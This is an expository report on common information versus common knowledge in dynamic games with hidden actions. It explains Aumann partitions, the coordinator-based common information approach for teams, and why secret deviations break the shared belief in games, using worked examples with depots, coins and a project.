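# Common information and common knowledge in dynamic games with hidden actions, and why teams and games differ

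## The setting: hidden actions, private observations and two meanings of "common"

A dynamic game with asymmetric information is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in a changing world, where each agent sees things that the others miss. Control engineers and economists both study such models. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) mentions road traffic, where drivers choose routes using online maps and their combined choices affect later traffic. It also mentions shopping platforms, where buyers leave reviews and sellers adjust prices in response. If all the agents want the same thing, the model describes a team rather than a game.

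An agent's full record of what it has seen and done grows every period, so a workable theory has to replace it with a summary, usually a probability distribution that the agent updates as new information arrives. Agents also need to predict one another, which is easier if they hold some of these summaries in common. "Common" can describe either data that everybody has observed or facts that everybody knows, knows that everybody knows, and so on. The two usually go together, but the difference matters a good deal in games with hidden actions.

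### The model

The version with hidden actions comes from Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023), in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*. There are N agents and a finite number of periods, t = 1, 2, ..., T. In period t the world is in a state X_t, and each agent i chooses an action A^i_t. The joint action A_t lists the actions of all N agents. The next state depends on the current state, on the joint action and on chance:

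X_{t+1} = f_t(X_t, A_t, noise)

Before acting in period t, agent i receives a private observation Y^i_t, and all agents receive a common observation Z_t:

Y^i_t = O^i_t(X_t, A_{t-1}, noise)

Z_t = O^c_t(X_t, A_{t-1}, noise)

The noise terms are independent of one another and of the first state X_1. All agents know the probability distribution of X_1 and the functions f_t, O^i_t and O^c_t. States, actions and observations come from finite sets, which avoids the need for measure theory. No agent sees what another agent does. Evidence of an action appears only in the next state and in the noisy observations that follow.

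For example, two depots in the same town send delivery vans each morning over a bridge or through a tunnel. The state is the condition of the two routes, which depends on the joint action because heavy use today means congestion and roadworks tomorrow. Each depot hears from its own drivers how long they queued, which is its private observation. Both dispatchers have the same public traffic map open, and know that they do, so the map is the common observation. It shows slow traffic on the bridge but not whose vans are in it, and neither dispatcher learns how many vans the other sent.

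Ouyang and colleagues assume that agents forget nothing. By period t the agents therefore share the record

C_t = (Z_1, ..., Z_t),

which is their common information. Agent i also holds the private information P^i_t, which consists of the observations Y^i_1, ..., Y^i_t and the agent's own past actions A^i_1, ..., A^i_{t-1}, leaving out anything that already appears in C_t. The dispatcher's own decisions are on the private side of the line, along with the drivers' reports.

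The split between common and private information depends on the problem, and Ouyang and colleagues list several familiar cases. In one, an informed player sees the state exactly, an uninformed player sees nothing of it, and both see all past actions. Then C_t is the history of actions, P^1_t is the history of states and P^2_t is empty. In another, agents see each other's actions immediately and each other's observations after a delay of d periods, so only each agent's last d observations remain private. In the extreme case, every agent secretly sets one component of the state and receives only private, noisy readings of the whole, so C_t is empty.

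### Strategies, teams and games

A strategy is a complete rule of behaviour. For each period and each record that agent i might hold by then, the strategy g^i assigns probabilities to the actions available:

g^i_t : (C_t, P^i_t) → probabilities over agent i's actions

A strategy profile g lists one strategy for every agent, and g^{-i} stands for the strategies of everyone except agent i. In each period agent i receives utility u^i_t(X_t, A_t), and U^i is the total over all periods.

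In a team, the agents share one objective and agree on their strategies in advance. The two depots form a team if they belong to one company that wants all its parcels delivered quickly. In a game, each agent has a separate objective and chooses a strategy that the others cannot see. The depots are in a game if they belong to rival firms. Both firms may expect the same profile of strategies, but neither is bound to follow it. A firm makes a secret deviation if, for example, it sends more vans over the bridge than predicted. The other firm does not see this and keeps interpreting the traffic map as if the prediction were true.

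The usual test of whether a prediction can last is equilibrium. A profile g is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent gains in expectation by changing strategy alone:

E[U^i under g^i and g^{-i}] ≥ E[U^i under h^i and g^{-i}], for every agent i and every strategy h^i

The agents make this comparison once, before anyone has observed anything, which makes the concept fairly permissive. Suppose one firm plans to jam the bridge with its own vans, at ruinous cost, if the map ever shows that its rival has used the bridge. If the plan keeps the rival away, the firm never has to carry it out, so its expected cost is zero. The profile can then pass the test even though the firm would not want to follow through if the map did show that the rival had used the bridge.

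Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such empty threats. It specifies strategies and a belief for every record an agent could hold, and it requires each strategy to be optimal from every point of the game onwards, including points that the predicted play never reaches. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs from the strategies, except after events that should have had probability zero. Economists have proposed several conditions on beliefs after such events. Tang and colleagues treat the resulting variants of the equilibrium separately, since a theorem that holds for one may fail for another. Ouyang and colleagues work with Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

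### Why agents cannot simply use everything they know

The first obstacle is the size of the strategies. Suppose every observation and action takes one of two values. By period t an agent has received t common and t private observations and has taken t − 1 actions, so there are 2^{3t−1} possible records of what it has seen and done. That is four records in period 1 and about 537 million in period 10, and a strategy must specify what to do for each. Tang and colleagues point out that even large corporations with ample computing power have to decide in real time and cannot carry out strategies of unlimited complexity.

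With one agent, the remedy is old. An agent who sees the state can discard the rest of the record, because only the current state matters for the future. An agent who sees the state only through noise can replace the record with a belief about the current state. That belief depends only on what the agent has seen and done, not on the strategy behind the actions. The remedy does not carry over directly to several agents because, as Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014) explain, agents with different information have different beliefs about the state. A dispatcher who wants to predict the rival's next move then has to estimate what the rival believes, which in turn depends on what the rival thinks the dispatcher believes.

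The other obstacle concerns what an observation means. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019), in *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems*, give a very small example. A fair coin toss fixes a number ω, either 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees ω and chooses U_1, also 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees U_1 but not ω, and chooses U_2 from 0, 1 and 2. The two are a team and want to keep the cost (ω + U_1 − U_2)² as low as possible, so agent 2 should name the sum of ω and U_1. There are two perfect ways to do it:

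| Agent 1's rule | What U_1 = 1 implies | Agent 2's matching rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: U_1 = ω | ω = 1, so the sum is 2 | U_2 = 2U_1 | 0 |
| Reverse: U_1 = 1 − ω | ω = 0, so the sum is 1 | U_2 = 1 | 0 |

Agent 2 is off by one every time if agent 1 copies while agent 2 always names 1, or if agent 1 reverses while agent 2 doubles. Agent 2 sees the same U_1 = 1 in both rows of the table but should respond differently in each, so no rule for agent 2 is best against both of agent 1's rules.

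Control theorists call this effect signalling. An action carries information that depends on the strategy behind the action, whether or not the player intends to communicate. A clear bridge on the traffic map may mean that the bridge is in good condition, or that the rival expected trouble there and kept away.

Signalling breaks dynamic programming, the standard method for solving problems over time. The method starts at the last period, finds the best action for every possible record, and works backwards. This works when the best last action does not depend on how earlier agents chose theirs. In the example it does, so agent 2's problem has no solution until someone specifies agent 1's rule. A team can specify it because its members agree on the rules beforehand. In a game, as Ouyang and colleagues note, the agents' incentives diverge and each agent's strategy is private information. Agent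 2 can then interpret agent 1's action only by using the predicted strategy.

### Common information and the hierarchy of knowledge

Common information is the list of observations that all agents have received and know that all have received. Koessler (2000), in the survey *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, illustrates the second condition with the story of two generals who can beat an enemy only by attacking together. One of them learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger, who very probably gets through but might not. The receiver sends back a confirmation, which might also get lost and so needs its own confirmation. However many messages arrive, the sender of the last one cannot be sure that it did, so the generals never attack if they insist on certainty. After a single successful message, both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, but this fact is still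 not common information in the terms used here. A model that included it in Z_t would assume that the generals know more than they do.

The generals lack common knowledge. In Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), an event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows this too, and so on without end. If both are present when something happens and see each other there, it becomes common knowledge at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows the fact. For example, every student in a class may have heard that the instructor will be late, while each thinks that nobody else has heard. When one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

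Let Ω be the set of possible states of the world, and let an event E be a subset of Ω. Let K¹(E) be the set of states in which every agent knows E, K²(E) the set of states in which every agent knows K¹(E), and so on. The event E is common knowledge in a state if that state belongs to Kⁿ(E) for every n ≥ 1.

Levels that seem absurdly high can change what people do. Koessler's survey includes a puzzle about three children who all wear red hats. Each sees the other two hats but not her own. A teacher repeatedly asks whether any child knows the colour of her own hat, and a child who knows may leave. At first, none of them knows. Then the teacher announces that at least one hat is red, and all three children leave the third time the teacher asks after that.

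Every child could already see two red hats, so everyone knew what the teacher said, and everyone knew that everyone knew it. This knowledge didn't extend to a third level, because a child who imagines her own hat is white can picture a second child who also imagines a white hat, and that second child pictures a third who sees no red. After the announcement, the children learn that at least two hats are red when nobody leaves at the first question, and that all three are when nobody leaves at the second. This is signalling again, since they can learn from nobody leaving only because each child expects the others to leave as soon as they can.

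### Aumann's partitions

Aumann found a way to avoid checking infinitely many levels one by one. Suppose agent i's information divides Ω into cells, so that in any state the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. These cells form the agent's information partition. The agent knows E when the cell containing the true state lies entirely inside E.

The meet of two agents' partitions is their finest common coarsening. We form it by merging cells only as much as needed for each cell of either agent to lie within a single merged cell. In Aumann's definition, an event E is common knowledge in a state if E contains the whole cell of the meet that includes that state.

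One of Aumann's own examples has four states, α, β, γ and δ:

- Agent 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}.
- Agent 2's cells are {α, β, γ} and {δ}.

The cell of the meet that contains α must also contain β, because agent 1 cannot tell them apart. It must contain γ, because agent 2 cannot tell γ from α or β, and it must contain δ, because agent 1 cannot tell δ from γ. The meet, which is the finest common coarsening of the agents' partitions, therefore has the single cell {α, β, γ, δ}, and the only event that is ever common knowledge is the trivial one that some state obtains.

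Suppose the true state is α, and let E = {α, β, γ} be the event "not δ". Agent 1 knows E because its cell, {α, β}, lies inside E. Agent 2's cell is {α, β, γ} in both states that agent 1 considers possible, so agent 2 also knows E, and agent 1 knows that agent 2 does. But agent 2 considers γ possible, and in γ agent 1's cell would be {γ, δ}, so agent 1 could not exclude δ. Agent 2 therefore does not know that agent 1 knows E, and the hierarchy fails at the second level.

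A small improvement in agent 2's information would make the event {α, β} common knowledge whenever α or β obtained. If agent 2 could also distinguish γ from the other states, its cells would be {α, β}, {γ} and {δ}, and the meet would have two cells, {α, β} and {γ, δ}.

The merging procedure also explains why the partition definition agrees with the hierarchy. Each step from one agent's cell to an overlapping cell of the other adds one "knows that" to the sentence. The states reachable from α by such steps are those that someone, at some level of the hierarchy, cannot rule out, and together they make up α's cell of the meet. Aumann points out that this requires the agents to know each other's partitions, and argues that the assumption involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person receives information in it. In the game with hidden actions,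 the observation functions are therefore part of what everyone knows.

### Where the two notions come apart

Common information is always common knowledge, but agents can also have common knowledge of things outside the common information. Suppose two agents look at the same coin, and the model treats what they see as private observations, so that Y^1_1 and Y^2_1 both equal the face of the coin and there is no common observation. Then C_1 is empty. But both agents' partitions have the cells {heads} and {tails}, so their meet does too, and the face of the coin is common knowledge.

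The result depends on each agent knowing that the other looked. If agent 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 looked, there are four possible states, "heads, looked", "heads, not looked", "tails, looked" and "tails, not looked". Agent 1 cannot tell "heads, looked" from "heads, not looked", or "tails, looked" from "tails, not looked". If agent 2 did not look, it cannot tell "heads, not looked" from "tails, not looked". These pairs link all four states, so the meet has a single cell. Heads is therefore not common knowledge, even when both agents have seen it.

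The modeller could correct the first coin example by entering the coin under Z_1. Nayyar and Teneketzis give an example with no such obvious correction. Five states, numbered 1 to 5, are equally likely. One agent learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the true state, another learns which of {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5} does, and a third can tell all five apart. No single observation goes to all three agents, but each agent's own observation reveals whether state 5 has occurred. The meet of their partitions consists of {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}, so it is common knowledge whether state 5 has occurred.

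Common information and common knowledge also differ in how they depend on strategies, as Nayyar's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Sequential Decision Making in Decentralized Systems*, explains. One can write down the common information without knowing anyone's strategy, because it depends only on who observes what, but common knowledge generally depends on the strategies. Suppose agent 1 sees a coin and then raises either the left or the right hand in full view of agent 2, who has not seen the coin. If both take it for granted that agent 1 raises the left hand for heads and the right for tails, the coin is common knowledge as soon as a hand goes up. If both expect the left hand whatever the coin shows, agent 2 learns nothing about the coin from a raised left hand, although the common information is the same as when a left hand signals heads.

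The word "knowledge" needs some care in a game, because agent 1 might secretly switch the hands and agent 2 would then be certain of something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, later called it unfortunate because common knowledge in his sense need not be true. After a secret deviation, it is still common knowledge that if agent 1 follows the predicted strategy, the coin shows heads.

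Common knowledge also covers whatever the agents can work out from what they share. If an event is common knowledge, then so is everything that it implies. Suppose the depots both start the day with a probability of one half that the bridge is congested. The map shows a warning with probability 0.9 when the bridge is congested and 0.2 when it is clear, and both depots know these figures. A warning appears. By Bayes' rule the probability of congestion, given the map alone, is

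(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 9/11, or about 0.82.

Nobody observed this number, and it is not in C_t, but it is common knowledge because each dispatcher can compute it and knows that the other can. Ouyang and colleagues call a belief common knowledge for the same reason. The agents share the observation and the rule for updating, so they share the resulting belief.

The probability of 9/11 need not match anyone's belief. A dispatcher whose drivers have just crossed an empty bridge will think congestion is much less likely, but still knows that 9/11 is the probability based on the map alone. Hidden actions widen the gap between this figure and private beliefs. The starting value of one half depends on yesterday's traffic, which depended on how many vans each depot sent, and neither depot saw the other's number. Both dispatchers therefore compute the starting value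 from the predicted numbers of vans. A dispatcher who secretly sent fewer vans than predicted knows that the figure rests on a false premise, but can compute it just as easily and knows that the rival is still using it.

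## Teams: one belief computed from common information is enough

If the two depots belong to one company, each dispatcher knows what the other depot would do for every report its drivers might bring. Neither dispatcher sees the other's vans, but a probability computed from the traffic map and the agreed rules no longer depends on an assumption about the other depot's behavior that could be wrong.

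In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis turned this into a general method for teams, which they call the common information approach. According to *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), other researchers had already used versions of it for particular cases, such as agents sharing their data after a delay or at regular intervals.

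### A coordinator who hands out rules

Nayyar and colleagues start with a one-period problem. Two agents see a common observation, each also sees a private one, and each then picks an action. Each observation and action takes one of two values. A strategy names an action for each of the four combinations of common and private observation, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the team has 16² = 256 pairs to compare.

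Most of this work is unnecessary. Once the agents have seen that the common observation is 0, each needs only a rule that gives an action for each value of its private observation. Each agent has 2² = 4 such rules, which makes 16 pairs, and there are another 16 pairs for the case where the common observation is 1. The team therefore finds its best strategies after 32 comparisons.

A rule of this kind is called a prescription. It maps an agent's private information to an action once the common information is fixed. We can imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information and chooses a prescription for each agent. For the depots, the coordinator would be a head office that sees only the public map. The right number of vans to send over the bridge depends on what the drivers reported, which the head office doesn't see, so it gives the depot a rule such as "if your drivers queued for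 more than ten minutes, send four vans over the bridge, and otherwise send ten".

Over several periods, the coordinator chooses a new set of prescriptions γ_t = (γ^1_t, ..., γ^N_t) each time, using the common information C_t:

γ^i_t : P^i_t → an action for agent i

The agents do no thinking of their own. Each one looks up its private information in the prescription and takes the action it finds there. There is now only one decision-maker, who faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent who sees the state of the world only through noise. The parts correspond as follows:

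- The hidden state is (X_t, P_t), where P_t = (P^1_t, ..., P^N_t) is everybody's private information.
- The coordinator's action is the set of prescriptions γ_t.
- The coordinator's next observation is Z_{t+1}.
- The utility in period t is u_t(X_t, γ_t(P_t)), where γ_t(P_t) is the joint action that results when all the agents apply their prescriptions.

The hidden state must include the private information because the actions depend on it. In the model, X_t, P_t and γ_t determine the probabilities of the next state, the next private information and the next common observation, regardless of what happened earlier.

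Hidden actions add no special difficulty in teams, because an agent's past actions are part of its private information and the coordinator treats them like anything else it cannot see. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) develops the theory of teams for the hidden-action model used in this report.

### The belief and its update

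Like any single agent, the coordinator can replace its record with a belief about the hidden state:

π_t(x, p) = P(X_t = x, P_t = p | c_t),

where c_t is the common information that has actually arrived. This is a probability distribution over the state of the world and everything that every agent privately knows.

The coordinator updates it in three steps. For each pair (x, p), the prescriptions say which actions the agents would take, namely γ_t(p). The model then gives the probability that these actions lead to a new state x′, new private information p′ and the common observation z_{t+1} that the coordinator has just seen. Adding up over all the pairs (x, p), weighted by the old belief, gives

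F(x′, p′) = Σ_{x,p} π_t(x, p) · P(x′, p′, z_{t+1} | x, p, γ_t(p)).

The last step is Bayes' rule, which rescales these numbers so that they sum to one:

π_{t+1}(x′, p′) = F(x′, p′) / (sum of F over all states and private information)

The whole calculation is π_{t+1} = η_t(π_t, γ_t, z_{t+1}). The function η_t depends only on the model, which all the agents know.

The best prescriptions come from dynamic programming, starting after the last period with V_{T+1} = 0 and working backwards:

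V_t(π) = max over γ of E[ u_t(X_t, γ(P_t)) + V_{t+1}(η_t(π, γ, Z_{t+1})) ]

In the expectation, (X_t, P_t) has distribution π. V_t(π) is the most the team can expect to earn from period t onwards when its common-information belief is π. Nayyar and colleagues write the same program with costs to minimise. In the previous section, dynamic programming failed because agent 2 could not find a best response without knowing agent 1's rule. The coordinator avoids this problem by choosing all the rules for a period together and carrying the effect of earlier rules forward in π.

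### Why the team loses nothing

The coordinator knows less than any of the agents, so one might expect its best plan to fall short of what the agents could achieve. But it chooses complete rules, and any strategy profile g is a collection of such rules. When the common information is c_t, the coordinator can simply prescribe

γ^i_t(p^i) = g^i_t(c_t, p^i).

Nayyar and colleagues show that this gives the team the same utility by fixing every random event in advance and comparing the two systems. The agents receive the same first observations in both, so they take the same first actions, which lead to the same second state, and so on until the last period.

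A coordinator's plan can also be translated back into strategies for the individual agents, so the team does not need an actual coordinator. Every agent knows C_t and the plan, and can therefore work out all the prescriptions and apply its own. If the plan refers to earlier prescriptions, the agents can reconstruct those too, because C_t contains everything the coordinator knew when it chose them. This requires that nothing is ever lost from the common information. Nayyar and colleagues point out that the belief update would no longer hold if the shared memory dropped old entries.

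The coordinator can also replace the common record with the belief π_t and do no worse. If two records lead to the same π_t, any plan for future prescriptions gives the same probabilities of future states, actions and common observations after either record, so a plan that is best after one is best after the other. A team can therefore achieve its optimum with strategies in which agent i's action depends only on π_t and P^i_t.

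The agents do not need to randomise either. Tavafoghi and colleagues explain that a randomised team strategy is optimal only if every strategy it might select is also optimal, so the team can choose one of those strategies beforehand and do just as well.

### From the shared belief to a private one

No agent ignores its own observations when it acts, and π_t does not ask it to. Since π_t covers everybody's private information, agent i can find its private belief by conditioning on the part that it knows:

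P(x, p^{-i} | p^i, c_t) = π_t(x, p^i, p^{-i}) / (sum of π_t over all x and p^{-i}, with p^i held fixed)

Here p^{-i} is the private information of everyone except agent i. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Garrido-Merchán writes out such a distribution for two rescuers. The correct door is the left or the right one with equal probability, and each rescuer privately receives a signal that names the correct door with probability 0.8. Before either acts, the shared belief is:

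| Correct door | Both signals say left | Only rescuer 1's says left | Only rescuer 2's says left | Both signals say right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If rescuer 1's signal is left, only the cases in the first two columns of numbers remain possible, and their probabilities sum to 0.5. Rescuer 1 therefore believes that the left door is correct with probability (0.32 + 0.08)/0.5 = 0.8, and that rescuer 2's signal is also left with probability (0.32 + 0.02)/0.5 = 0.68. Rescuer 1 can also use the table to work out what rescuer 2 would believe after either signal.

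This removes the regress in which each dispatcher has to estimate what the other believes about its beliefs. The dispatchers' private beliefs differ, and neither knows the other's, but both can derive every possible private belief from one distribution they share. Nayyar and colleagues point out that an agent cannot predict exactly what another will do, but it knows exactly how the other agent's private information determines that agent's action.

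### Guessing a bit

A small example illustrates the program. Agent 1 sees a bit X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and picks an action A, also 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees A but not X, and has to guess X. The team receives 1 if the guess is right, and loses 0.2 whenever agent 1 picks A = 1.

The last period is easy. Let q be the probability that X = 1 given the common information. Agent 2 has no private information, so its prescription is just a guess, and the best guess is whichever value is more likely:

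V_2(q) = max(q, 1 − q)

In the first period, agent 1 has four possible prescriptions. For each one, the coordinator computes the expected cost of the action, finds q after each action agent 2 might see, and adds the average of V_2.

| Agent 1's prescription | q after A = 0 | q after A = 1 | Expected cost | Chance of a right guess | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: A = X | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
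| Reverse: A = 1 − X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always 0 | 1/2 | cannot happen | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | cannot happen | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |

If agent 1 copies the bit, for example, it loses 0.2 half the time and agent 2 always learns the bit, so the value is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Always choosing 0 avoids this loss but is much worse overall, because agent 2 then learns nothing from the action. Randomising would not help. If agent 1 copied the bit nine times out of ten and reversed it otherwise, the expected loss would still be 0.1, but agent 2 would guess right only nine times out of ten, so the value would fall to 0.8.

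Copying and reversing are equally good, so the team has to settle on one, as in the coin-toss example of the previous section. Its members can agree in advance how to break such ties, for example by always choosing the first optimal prescription on a list.

An older method, which improves one agent's strategy at a time, can miss both of the good prescriptions. Suppose agent 1 always chooses 0 and agent 2 always guesses 0, whatever it sees. Agent 1 cannot gain by changing alone, because agent 2 ignores the action and choosing 1 only costs money. Agent 2 cannot gain either, because an action that is always 0 carries no information, so the method stops with a value of 0.5. The coordinator avoids this by considering agent 1's prescription together with the guesses that would suit it.

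Reasoning about one agent at a time also fails to show that the agents can replace C_t with π_t. If agent 2's actions depend on a detail of the common record that π_t omits, agent 1 may need that detail to predict agent 2, in which case agent 1's best response depends on it too. To show that the detail is unnecessary, Nayyar and colleagues had to let all the agents drop it at once.

### When the prescription changes, everyone's beliefs change

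The table shows signalling, since q after A = 1 can be 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on agent 1's prescription. The information an action reveals depends on what agent 1 would have done if it had seen the other value of X. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe these hypothetical actions as counterfactual. Their version of the belief update keeps only the private observations for which the prescription would have produced the action that everyone saw.

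The prescription γ appears twice in the dynamic program because it determines both the team's utility in the current period and how everyone will interpret the next common observation. The coordinator therefore has to recompute the next belief for each prescription it considers.

Suppose the coordinator starts from copying and considers switching agent 1 to "always 0", but keeps the update that goes with copying. Under that update, A = 0 implies X = 0, so V_2 is 1 after the action. Since the action is free and the guess seems certain to be right, the coordinator assigns "always 0" a value of 1, when the true value is 0.5. With the correct update, agent 2 learns nothing about X from A = 0, and the coordinator sees that the switch is a mistake.

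The recalculation is valid because agents in a team never change prescriptions in secret. They agree on the plan together, so if agent 1 adopts a new rule, agent 2 uses that rule to interpret agent 1's actions. In a game, an agent can deviate in secret, and the others then keep using the same update rule as before. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, therefore hold the update rule fixed when finding an agent's best action.

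Agents don't need a shared objective for the belief π_t to be correct. In the first part of their work, Tavafoghi and colleagues define agents as "non-strategic" if the others know their strategies, and they allow such agents to have different utilities. The belief is correct for these agents too, because its update uses the strategies they actually follow. A shared objective adds a reason to expect agents to keep to the agreed strategies, and it gives the coordinator a single quantity to maximise.

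Because a team knows its members' strategies, it also need not plan for events those strategies rule out. If the prescription is "always 0", agent 2 will never see A = 1, so the team needs no belief for that case. In a game, agent 1 might choose 1 anyway.

### The price

The coordinator's problem has one decision-maker but a great many possible decisions. If agent i has |A^i| actions and its private information can take |P^i| values, it has |A^i|^|P^i| prescriptions, and the coordinator chooses one for every agent at once. Garrido-Merchán gives some counts for a single period:

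| Agents | Values of private information | Actions | Prescriptions per agent | Joint choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of possible prescriptions grows quickly as private information accumulates. An agent that receives one private bit per period has seen one of 32 possible strings by period 5. Even if it has only two actions and ignores its own past moves, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, prescriptions for it.

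Computer scientists call the team problem a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. According to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), solving one optimally is NEXP-complete, and the hardness extends to approximate solutions. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the hardest of them provably take more than polynomial time to solve. A single-agent POMDP over a finite number of periods is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that no efficient translation can turn every team problem into a POMDP of moderate size, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

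The approach still greatly reduces computation when the agents share most of what they observe. If they have no private information, a prescription is just an action and π_t is the ordinary belief of a single decision-maker. If they share everything after a fixed delay, their private information stops growing, and so does the number of prescriptions. When private information does keep growing, the agents need to summarise it too, and a team needs a stricter kind of summary than a game does to keep its optimum. With no common information, the coordinator has nothing to observe and must fix every rule in advance, as in Witsenhausen's 1973 approach.

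The team can solve its POMDP with existing software. Most POMDP algorithms exploit the shape of the value function. In the bit-guessing example, V_2(q) = max(q, 1 − q) is the maximum of two linear functions, one for each guess. In general, V_t is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, so a program can store it as a list of those functions and discard any that are never the largest.

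Larger problems need approximations. Foerster and colleagues trained a neural network to choose prescriptions for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Their network chose an action for each possible private observation separately, so the work grew in proportion to the number of observations instead of exponentially. They also treated the unseen cards as roughly independent of one another when updating the belief. The network explored by trying out random prescriptions, using a random seed that all the players shared before the game, so everyone knew which prescription was in force and could interpret each move correctly. With two players, the method averaged 24.174 points, about 9 more than the best learning agents published before it, compared with about 24.9 for players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

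More recent work faces the same trade-off. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) applies the common information approach to retailers who decide what to stock and when to share their data. Its approximate algorithm comes close to the optimum only when there are few retailers, small inventories and few levels of demand. For larger chains, the paper suggests deriving rules of thumb from the small solutions, such as sharing data whenever any retailer sees a large jump in demand. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration* returns to improving strategies by repeated best responses, partly because agents do not always have common information to exploit. It accepts a local optimum, which in the bit-guessing example could mean getting 0.5 when 0.9 was possible.

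## Why the single belief fails when an agent can deviate in secret

A team changes its plan openly, whereas an agent in a game can change its plan in secret. In the bit-guessing example, if the two agents agree to switch from copying the bit to reversing it, agent 2 reverses its reading of the actions and the value is still 0.9. If agent 1 switches without telling agent 2, every guess is wrong and the value falls to −0.1. A teammate has no reason to switch secretly, but an opponent who gains from wrong guesses does.

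### Predicted and actual strategies

Tavafoghi and colleagues write g* for the strategy profile the agents expect and g for the one they actually follow. They use Nash's idea that all agents share the same prediction.

The team's update rule was π_{t+1} = η_t(π_t, γ_t, z_{t+1}), where γ_t is the set of prescriptions in use. Suppose the agents expect γ*, and agent i considers a deviation that would change γ* to γ.

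- If agent i announces the switch, γ determines how likely each common observation is, and everyone computes η_t(π_t, γ, z_{t+1}).
- If agent i switches in secret, γ still determines how likely each common observation is, but the others compute η_t(π_t, γ*, z_{t+1}).

A deviator can sometimes exploit the mismatch. If a depot sends fewer vans over the bridge than its rival expects, the map shows light traffic, and the rival concludes that the bridge is in good condition. Tavafoghi and colleagues mention in the first part of their work that a strategic agent may gain by misleading others this way.

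An agent deciding whether to deviate needs to know how the others would react to what happens afterward. So g*, unlike a team's plan, must also specify what agents do after records that cannot arise if everyone follows it.

### A project that may be good

A project is good or bad with equal probability. In period 1, agent 1 can work on it or shirk, and agent 2, who is paying for the project, cannot see which. If agent 1 works on a good project, there is a success with probability 1/2. A bad project never succeeds, and neither does a good one if agent 1 shirks. Both agents see whether there is a success. In the model, the quality of the project is the state, agent 1's choice is a hidden action, and whether there is a success is the common observation.

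Both agents expect agent 1 to work, and no success comes. If agent 1 did work, the probability of a good project without a success was 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the probability of a bad project without a success was 1/2. Bayes' rule gives

P(good | worked, no success) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

If agent 1 shirked, a success was never possible, so its absence carries no information about the project and the probability stays at 1/2.

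| What happened | Agent 1's belief that the project is good | Agent 2's belief that the project is good |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 worked, as both expected | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 1 secretly shirked | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The two agreed that agent 1 would shirk | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The common information is the same in all three rows. After a secret deviation, agent 1 needs both numbers. It uses 1/2 to judge the project and 1/3 to predict whether agent 2 will keep paying, because agent 2 bases that decision on 1/3.

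The deviator's belief also affects whether deviating is worthwhile. Suppose there is a second and final period, work costs agent 1 one unit each time, and the project ends once it succeeds. Agent 2 has promised a bonus of 5 for a success in period 1 and 6 for a success in period 2. If agent 1 works in period 1 without success, its belief falls to 1/3, and working again is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 6 − 1 = 0. Working in both periods is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 5 − 1 = 0.25. If agent 1 shirks in period 1, its belief is still 1/2, so working in period 2 is worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 6 − 1 = 0.5. Agent 1 does better by shirking first, so working in both periods is not an equilibrium.

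Agent 1 is willing to work in both periods only if the first bonus is at least 6. If we used the belief of 1/3 for the deviator as well, the second period would wrongly seem to be worth nothing after shirking, and the prediction would pass the test with 0.25 against 0.

### Zero divided by zero

The shared belief that works for teams does not contain the deviator's number. It covers everybody's private information, which here includes agent 1's past action. If we build it from the prediction that agent 1 works, it looks like this after no success:

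| | Agent 1 worked | Agent 1 shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad project | 2/3 | 0 |

Each member of a team computes its private belief by conditioning this distribution on what it privately knows. If agent 1 worked, it divides 1/3 by the column total of 1 and gets 1/3. If it shirked, the same calculation is 0 divided by 0, so its belief is undefined.

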